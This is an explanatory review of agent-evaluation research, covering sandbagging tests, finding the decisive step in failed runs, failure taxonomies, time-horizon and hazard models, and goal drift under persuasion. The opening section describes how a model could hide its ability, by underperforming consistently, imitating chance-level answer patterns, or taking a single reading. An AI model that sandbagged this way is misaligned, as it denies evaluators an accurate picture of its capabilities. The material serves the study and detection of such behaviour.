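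### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. It can distort any measure that estimates ability from test results. The table shows how it could change the results in the tower example, where random pairs average 15.0 cm.

| Where the model underperforms | Simulated ceiling | Actual tower | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17.2 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.68 |
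| Only in the separate measuring test | 16.4 cm | 16.5 cm | 1.07 |
| Only in the tower task | 17.2 cm | 15.6 cm | 0.27 |
| In both, to a similar degree | 16.4 cm | 15.95 cm | 0.68 |

A model that underperforms only in the tower task gets an unexpectedly low score, and the commenter in *GDM paper* suggests using such a score as a warning sign. If the model underperforms consistently, its score doesn't change, and the evaluator will underestimate its ability without noticing.

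*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a test from clinical psychology that does not require an independent estimate of ability. A person who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and would give ten or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests.

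Checking for below-chance scores did not work on the small models tested. When told to underperform, they favoured an answer position instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the third of four options still scores about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) therefore shuffled the options to see whether a model's choices follow the position or the content. According to the paper, a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a model that doesn't know the answers.

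Another approach is to change the model's reason to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares answers to the same question with and without a warning that the model has answered ten questions correctly and will lose some of its capabilities if it gets more right. Because only the warning differs, a drop in accuracy suggests deliberate underperformance. The comparison fails if the model also holds back without the warning.

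In the block-building tasks, the evaluator can also compare an agent's answer with every reading it received. In one measuring test, Gemini 1.5 Flash received readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm and submitted their average, 9.26 cm. A model that submitted 7 cm after the same readings would be either very bad at arithmetic or underperforming, and a separate arithmetic test could help show which. But a model could also hide its ability by taking only one reading and submitting it unchanged, which would look exactly like a lack of persistence.

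## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

To fix an agent, a developer needs to know which step of a failed run to change, and that step often comes before the one where the failure becomes visible. A conventional program usually stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

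### Testing which error decided the outcome

A developer should first rule out a faulty task or grader, like the one that rejected correct answers on CORE-Bench. The next steps are:

1. Read the full record and list every error, starting with the earliest.
2. Restore the state just before each error and let the agent continue many times. In half of these continuations, repeat the agent's original step. In the other half, replace it with a correct one.
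3. Compare the two success rates.

The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) traces this definition to Who&When, a benchmark on failures in systems of cooperating agents.

Suppose a user wants an agent to find the cheapest train that arrives before noon on Friday. This invented record shows what the agent did and how many of 20 continuations succeeded after each version of a step.

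| Step | What the agent does | Successes, step unchanged | Successes, step corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens Saturday's timetable | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | Notices the date and opens Friday's timetable | – | – |
| 3 | Mistakes departure times for arrival times and notes that train C arrives at 11:20 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | Picks train C, the cheapest on its list | – | – |
| 5 | Enters the traveller's details | – | – |
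| 6 | Pays without checking the arrival time on the payment page | 0 | 14 |
| 7 | Sees on the ticket that the train arrives at 12:50, asks for a refund and is refused | 0 | 0 |

The first error did little or no harm, because the agent noticed the wrong date straight away. The decisive error was the misreading at step 3. No refund request at step 7 would have produced the right ticket, although someone who reads the record from the end would see the refused refund and might blame that step.

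Correcting step 6 would also have saved most runs. Step 3 counts as decisive only because it came first. A developer might still prefer to fix step 6, since a check before payment would catch other misreadings too.

The continuations with the original step are essential for comparison. A developer who corrected step 1 and reran the task once would have a 65% chance of success, and might then conclude that the wrong timetable caused the failure. But the agent succeeds almost as often without this correction, because it usually reads the columns correctly on a fresh attempt.

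The replacement should correct only the error. If the corrected note also reminds the agent that the train must arrive before noon, any improvement may come from the reminder instead of the correction. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a method called REFLECT therefore also tests a placebo message and a correction at the wrong step.

Some errors, such as mistakenly buying a ticket, also change the world outside the conversation. To undo the purchase, the evaluator has to restore the bank account and the reservation as well as correct the record. If the evaluator only deleted the payment from the record, the ticket would still be paid for, and the agent would continue from a situation that could never have occurred. Misreading a timetable changes nothing outside the conversation, so correcting the agent's notes is enough.

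Testing every step of a 40-step run in this way would take 1,600 continuations. A binary search for the point where the chance of success dropped needs fewer. Rollouts from step 20 show whether the drop came before or after that step, and halving the remaining stretch each time locates the drop after about six such tests. This works well only if most of the drop happened at one point.

### Human annotators, judge models and replay

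Many researchers ask people or judge models to find the error in a run's record instead of replaying the run. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds independently marked the earliest step that a developer could usefully correct. All three chose the same step in 73.88% of runs, and at least two did in 95.90%, so two annotators picked at random would agree in about 81% of runs. The three agreed less on the main type of failure, with a kappa of 0.62. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and could overrule the others.

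This is good agreement for a difficult task, but the annotators could still be wrong. They didn't have to show that correcting the step would change the outcome, so they could all have blamed the same harmless error.

Judge models have done much worse. *AgenTracer* reports that reasoning models generally identified the source of a failure less than 10% of the time. The paper's own small model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained for this task, outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Those two models are outdated, so newer judges may be considerably better.

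Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that full records improved accuracy by up to 76.5% over records of only the agents' outputs. In the train example, a judge that saw the agent's note about an 11:20 arrival but not the timetable could not spot the misreading. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judges only the final response and the correct answer, and found that they could disagree about the cause of failure even with identical inputs and definitions.

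Judges are more reliable on the easier question of whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators agreed on this with a kappa of 0.929 on a software-engineering benchmark. A judge based on GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task, which would make an agent look better than it is.

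To test judges properly, researchers need failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro* produced 12,326 of them by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. If the agent generated the beginning again instead, it might make different choices before the error. But an agent can also fail after a good beginning without an inserted error. If it would do so 20% of the time, some of the failures in such a dataset have a different cause from the one on the label. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own.

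Replaying a run from a saved state directly tests whether a step caused the failure, but only if the restored copy behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this at 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model to choose the actions, so any difference had to come from the environment.

Five copies restored from the same saved state always behaved the same way as each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position of the random number generator, so different tool calls failed in the copies than in the original run. Once the researchers saved that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

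An evaluator who compared only the copies with one another, or only the final scores, would have missed the problem. The fixed program retried failed calls and always ended with the same score. Evaluators should therefore compare the restored run with the original step by step before anyone edits it. Those who compare average success rates don't need identical continuations, but the restored environment must produce each kind of event as often as the original did.

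Few researchers restore a working state in the middle of a run and let the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. In one classification, one paper did this, and in the other, three did. AgentLocate, for example, defines the decisive step by what would happen after a correction, but its judge only infers this from the record of the run.

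### Sorting failures into categories

Developers with thousands of failed runs often want to know which kinds of failure are most common. MAST, a widely used taxonomy for multi-agent systems, has 14 failure types in three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of results. The categories were refined until human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a taxonomy for long tasks in which agents have to discover hidden rules. In one task, the agent works in a simulated laboratory, crossing alien organisms that carry three copies of each gene to work out how size, colour and shell shape are inherited. In the standard setting, runs averaged more than 60 tool calls. The best of the five models, all now outdated, averaged 14.33 points out of 100, compared with 26.52 for people.

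The researchers read the records and identified eight types of failure, which they attributed to two root causes. The first is in-context locking, in which an agent holds on to its early assumptions or habits. The second is a lack of basic abilities such as planning or memory.

| Type of failure | Typical sign | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive looping | Repeats steps that yield nothing new | Locking |
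| Premature convergence | Stops considering alternatives despite contrary evidence | Both |
| Incoherent planning | Makes contradictory plans or skips prerequisites | Missing ability |
| Misaligned tool usage | Picks the wrong tool or misreads its output | Both |
| Memory issues | Forgets constraints or known facts | Missing ability |
| Uncontrolled experiments | Changes several factors at once | Missing ability |
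| Error propagation | Repeats the same error after negative feedback | Both |
| Environment mis-modelling | Keeps predicting the wrong result | Missing ability |

In one run in the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly crossed blue organisms with white ones. Each time it got blue and white offspring and wrote that this suggested or confirmed incomplete dominance or co-dominance. In fact, blue was completely dominant over white, which fits offspring that are blue or white with no mixture. The agent continued for dozens of steps, writing nearly identical notes.

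Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the runs. Its instructions listed the possible root causes next to each type of failure, so the labels aren't independent evidence for those causes. For example, a run labelled as looping fits the locking explanation by definition.

As further evidence of locking, Luo and colleagues measured GLM-4.5's token entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. Entropy fell during the runs, meaning the text became more predictable, then rose slightly at the end. The fall is consistent with locking, but text also becomes more predictable when an agent has learned how the environment works or keeps using the same format. These agents' instructions required them to state a thought and a plan in a fixed format.

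A better test would remove the early assumption from the history and see whether the agent explores more widely. The researchers tried something similar to help agents with long runs. When the conversation neared the model's length limit, they deleted everything except the system prompt and told the agent to reread its notes. They report that this made additional steps more useful, but this doesn't show that locking was the problem, because the deletion also shortened the conversation and the notes could have preserved the early assumption.

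The researchers directly varied one suspected cause, the number of hidden rules in a grid game. With one rule, GLM-4.5 identified it 34.4% of the time. With five, it identified only 5.62% of the rules, and the researchers concluded that agents struggle mainly with sustaining their reasoning over long tasks. But the model identified about 0.34 rules per run when there was one rule and 0.28 when there were five. If it had been equally good at finding each of the five, it would have found about 1.7. The total may have failed to grow because the task was longer, because several effects were hard to separate, or because the model chose to stop early.

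### Why a common label may not be a cause

Patterns common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong result, was the label that best separated failed from successful runs.

| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
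|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

If half of all runs fail, a labelled run by Gemini 3 Flash has an 83% chance of having failed, compared with 65% for GPT-OSS-120B. The label is therefore only a weak sign of failure for GPT-OSS-120B.

Even a strong association would not show that better checking would fix the runs. An agent that has misread its evidence will often approve the wrong answer because of the same misreading, so checking again may not help. In the train example, checking the arrival time before paying did help, but only the continuations could show this. MAST's creators tested changes to the design of whole systems, which improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. These gains are evidence that the design changes work, but they don't confirm the label on any particular run.

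Counts of labels also reflect how researchers chose the tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied ActBench, a safety benchmark in which harmful content reaches an agent through different channels. Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either channel is more dangerous.

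The same caution applies to a label such as "history error accumulation" in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), because a judge model assigned it after the runs had ended. Experiments that change the history or the state provide better evidence that early errors cause later ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe two of them:

- *ChainSWE* (2026) had coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each bug, but only 36.5% when they had to continue with the code left by earlier fixes.
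- *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the apparent source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

The second result may help explain why a misreading can go uncorrected for so long. An agent may be less likely to question the note "train C arrives at 11:20" if it wrote the note itself than if a user wrote it.

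### Warning signs during a run

If signs of failure appeared early enough, a monitor could stop the agent or ask a person for help. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines coherence as acting consistently with a single, evolving understanding of the goal and the plan. An agent loses coherence when it drifts from the goal, forgets earlier commitments or contradicts itself.

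*Strained Coherence* (2026) studied a more specific sign, in which an agent notes a conflict while reasoning but carries on regardless. For example, an agent booking a train might write that the payment page shows a later arrival time than its notes do, then pay anyway. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for this pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen model on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The failure rate was 47 percentage points higher in runs with the pattern than in runs without it.

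The result is promising but uncertain. In 43 runs by Gemma 4 31B, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Some of those runs contained no written reasoning, so the judge had nothing to examine. In the third of these runs with the most text, the difference was 30 points. No human annotators have yet confirmed the judge's labels.

A simpler detector that looked for particular words did almost as well as the judge. When both flagged the same share of Qwen runs, 88% of the runs it flagged failed, compared with 94% of those the judge flagged. In a sample of 44, this difference is two or three runs at most. The ten runs that both detectors flagged all failed, but with so few runs the true failure rate could be as low as 69%.

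The sign also appears late, on average 83% to 84% of the way through the run. In a 40-step run, that is around step 33, which may be early enough to prevent an irreversible last step but too late to save most of the work.

Errors in an agent's picture of the world may appear before errors in its actions. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) used simulated tasks in which they knew the true state at every step, and found that agents lost track of that state before starting to take invalid actions. In the train example, the agent's note was wrong from step 3, but its actions looked reasonable until it paid.

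A monitor could regularly ask the agent what it believes about the state of the task and compare its answers with the actual state. This is possible only where the monitor can look up that state, and the questions themselves might change how the agent behaves. A false belief that comes before a failure also may not have caused it. To test whether it did, an evaluator could restart the run several times from the point where the belief first became wrong, tell the agent the true state in some continuations but not others, and compare the success rates.

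## How failure grows with the length of the task

Every step gives an agent another opportunity to fail. In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps H an agent can complete with probability s:

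H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task the agent can handle, although a test of single steps would hardly show the difference. But real agents correct some of their mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others, so this prediction needs testing.

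### Time horizons and the constant hazard

Researchers rarely know how many steps a real task takes, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR tests each model on many tasks and fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists two time horizons for each model, the task lengths at which the curve predicts 50% and 80% success.

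Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, measured in human time, if the agent has not failed yet. With a constant hazard, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

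If this hypothesis is right, METR's data should show an 80% horizon that is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 was even further from the predicted ratio, with horizons of 27 and 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, a ratio of 0.09.

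In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the constant hazard in favour of a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k determines whether the hazard falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1). The estimated k for AI agents was about 0.6, which implies that the ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon is 0.32^(1/0.6) = 0.15. For humans, k was about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, because its estimated k was similar to that of other models despite its unusually low ratio.

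The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. If the 50% horizon is 289 minutes, the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes with a constant hazard but 15 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but according to Ord it predicts 99% horizons about 20 times as long. The available data aren't enough to show which is right.

### The latest horizons

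METR published its latest update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and need to be checked against METR's report. The full title of that report, shortened here to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the statement that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

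Estimating a model's horizon is difficult partly because METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. In an earlier measurement, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." How METR treats cheating can also change an estimate by a large factor, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

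The November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's. It argues from the same data that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A time horizon therefore applies to a particular kind of task, and a week-long horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week.

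### How unequal tasks can imitate a falling hazard

The low ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 could come from differences between tasks, even if the hazard is constant within each one. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%.

| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 52% | 98% | 80% |
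| 286 minutes | 0.1% | 83% | 50% |

The ratio of the two horizons is 28/286 = 0.10, almost the same as for Opus 4.5. The overall hazard starts at about 1% per minute and falls to about 0.07%, because at greater lengths nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the overall rates might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and noted that differences between people could likewise explain why human success falls so slowly.

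Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version. METR's curve has the form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β). If its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, then β is at most 1, and either a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or a mixture of tasks with rising hazards can produce exactly the same curve. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two, because METR never observes the same task at several lengths.

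Repeated runs of the same task provide additional information. With a constant hazard, completing a 30-minute task twice is exactly as likely as completing a similar 60-minute task once. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of the 60-minute task is riskier than the first, so two 30-minute runs are the safer option. In the Weibull case,

P(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

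For k = 2, completing a 30-minute task twice is as likely as completing a 42-minute task once. By the same reasoning, a constant hazard predicts that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is four times shorter than for one. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which would suggest a rising hazard.

Zhao estimated 1/k from METR's published runs. A value below 1 means the hazard rises. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the table shows how many had a 95% confidence interval entirely below 1.

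| Runs compared | Original tasks | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only runs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that human testers had timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the five models in the first column, so its low ratio is poor evidence that its hazard falls during a task. Zhao also found no model in the main analyses with an interval entirely above 1. But the evidence for a rising hazard is weak too, because it disappears on the later tasks when Zhao uses only measured human times.

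The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one extended. If difficulty grows faster than human time, the estimates will show a rising hazard even if agents don't become less reliable as they work. The preprint has a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and reports checking the proofs personally. Independent researchers should check them too.

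### Making a task longer without making it harder

Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of task length by giving models a very easy task that required no planning. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model only has to carry out the steps, because the words it is given serve as the plan and the dictionary contains the knowledge it needs.

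All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, even though they needed no additional knowledge for the task.

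Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could still have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Some models did worse than on turn 1 even when the history had no errors, so the length of the conversation mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a mistake may be a plausible continuation of a history full of mistakes.

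Larger models handled longer tasks better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were almost perfect on turn 100 when their earlier answers were correct, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve this problem, but removing old turns from the conversation reduced it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every previous answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

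However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns. The measure used there counts only runs without any mistake, and until the first mistake there are no errors in the history to imitate. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where an agent can continue after an error, because one error then makes the next more likely, so the hazard would rise after the first mistake.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its accuracy per step would be about 99.99%. These models are now outdated, and the task is much simpler than most agent work. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning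 in more realistic tests, including simulated shopping and household tasks.

### Where agents break in different domains

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so repeating a failed click 50 times doesn't make the task longer. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for less than $200 takes at least eight actions.

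The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks in an operating system, or by combining several independent tasks. They mainly tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and collected more than 3,100 runs. Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, but the drop came at different points:

- **Websites:** after very few extensions.
- **Operating systems and databases:** later, after a stretch of moderate performance.
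- **Simulated robots:** steeply, with even a small increase in length.

If an agent has a fixed 80% chance of completing each subtask, its overall success falls steadily as subtasks are added, from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%. A sharp drop later on means that something about the longer tasks makes each part harder or lets errors spread. HORIZON doesn't show which, because its method of lengthening tasks can also add decisions and require the agent to keep track of several goals. The point of collapse depends on both the model and the domain, so a developer can't assume that a number of steps that is safe for databases is also safe for websites.

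The researchers had a judge model label each failed run with one or more of seven types of failure. Errors made while the agent works, such as bad plans and misread instructions, made up 72.5% of the failures. Limits of memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions made up the other 27.5%. The paper distinguishes losing information from memory from ignoring a constraint that is still in the conversation. For example, one agent applied a filter for new products and later put a refurbished one in its basket. A larger memory would help only if the filter had dropped out of the conversation.

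The researchers checked the labels on 40 failed runs. Two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.61, and the judge agreed with one human annotator with a kappa of 0.84. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge was more accurate than the experts, because if experts often disagree, a judge can match one of them closely and still assign labels that the other would reject. Forty runs is also a small sample for seven types of failure across four domains. The labels are useful for deciding which transcripts to read, but small differences between the types mean little.

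### Random and systematic failures

If an agent fails the same task in the same way every time, the cause is probably a stable fault. If it fails differently each time, another attempt may succeed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to study whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting incoherently. They split a model's error into two parts:

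error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's program passed. If a model passes test j with probability q_j, the error on that test is 1 − q_j, and its parts are (1 − q_j)² and q_j(1 − q_j). Over all tests,

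error-incoherence = Σ q_j(1 − q_j) / Σ (1 − q_j).

The same calculation works for two train-booking agents whose tickets must be cheap and arrive on time.

| | Ticket is cheap | Ticket arrives on time | Average score | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Agent A may be ignoring the arrival time, while agent B is unreliable at both requirements. The average score can't tell them apart.

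Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

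The length of an attempt is more a sign of random failure than a cause of it. The model itself determined how long each attempt became, and it may reason for longer when it is already unsure. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent either. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a steady path to it.

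Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The main weakness of this argument is that wrong goals are not the only cause of bias. A model that never passes a test because it lacks the skill has an error-incoherence of 0, just like a model that deliberately fails it. If training raises the unskilled model's pass rate to 30%, its error-incoherence rises to 0.30, although it has only become more capable.

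An agent whose results vary can still consistently pursue a wrong goal. For example, it might always try to book the ticket with the highest commission but often fail at the payment page. The researchers chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe the training goals were well specified. They expect bias to dominate if developers train capable models on badly specified goals, so their findings offer little reassurance about that case.

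Results on METR's tasks are more consistent. Nguyen and Fithian, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that a model's repeated runs of the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Some of these tasks are far too easy or too hard for the model. Still, a developer who reruns a failed task can't count on a different result.

Combining several answers reduces only random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers would reduce a variance of 0.25 to about 0.06 but leave a squared bias of 0.25 unchanged. An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this method, because actions such as buying a ticket can't be averaged.

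### Separating length from what comes with it

Longer tasks usually have longer transcripts, but Chen and colleagues distinguish a long task, which requires many actions, from a long context, which lets the model consider a lot of text at once. An agent program can complete a long task with a short context by summarising earlier steps, though the summaries may leave out something important. Evaluators can therefore vary how much text the model sees while keeping the number of actions fixed.

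The clearest comparison measures an agent's success on the same step after different histories. A hypothetical test would have an agent book ten unrelated train journeys and measure its success on the tenth.

| What comes before the tenth booking | Success on the tenth booking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| Unrelated text as long as nine bookings | 94% |
| Nine correct bookings | 94% |
| Nine bookings, three of them wrong | 85% |

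Here the additional text lowers success by 3 percentage points, and the earlier errors lower it by another 9. The wrong bookings should not change what the tenth booking requires, for example by using up the traveller's money, because the last row would then combine self-conditioning with the effect of a harder task. If the agent had succeeded only 85% of the time with no history, the booking itself would have been difficult, and a shorter conversation would not have helped.

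Longer tasks can also give an agent more time to notice and repair its mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.2%, which raises its 50% horizon from 69 to 346 steps. If errors on one step in ten are irreversible, the horizon falls to about 247 steps. To measure recovery directly, an evaluator can insert an error into a saved run and count how often the agent repairs it.

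In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. One difference is that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes. An agent that achieves a long horizon on METR's tasks by repairing its errors would probably have a shorter one in work where a single wrong payment or deleted file can't be undone.

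## How pressure, distraction and faulty surroundings break goal pursuit

An agent that completes a task in an undisturbed test may fail it when someone urges it to do something else, a tool breaks, or the program running it shortens the conversation. To measure the effect of one of these conditions, an evaluator runs the task with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

### Separating a changed goal from lost skill

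Suppose the train agent has to book the cheapest train that arrives before noon, while the traveller's colleague sends emails praising a low-emission train. These invented results include a control with equally long emails about the weather.

| Result of 100 runs | No emails | Emails about the weather | Emails praising the low-emission train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest suitable train | 80 | 76 | 50 |
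| Low-emission train | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| Another wrong train, or no ticket | 18 | 22 | 23 |

The colleague's emails lower the success rate by 30 points. The weather emails lower it by four points, so distraction accounts for about four of the 30. Nearly all of the remaining drop comes from the agent booking the low-emission train, which suggests that it changed its goal rather than became worse at booking.

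The evaluator can check this by swapping the goals, so that the agent has to book the low-emission train while the emails praise the cheapest one. If the agent reliably books whichever train it is told to when nobody argues against it, a lack of skill probably doesn't explain its failures under pressure.

An agent can also depart from its goal by doing nothing, for example by keeping a wrong ticket that it could still return. A score that counts only purchases would miss this.

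### Goal drift in a trading simulation

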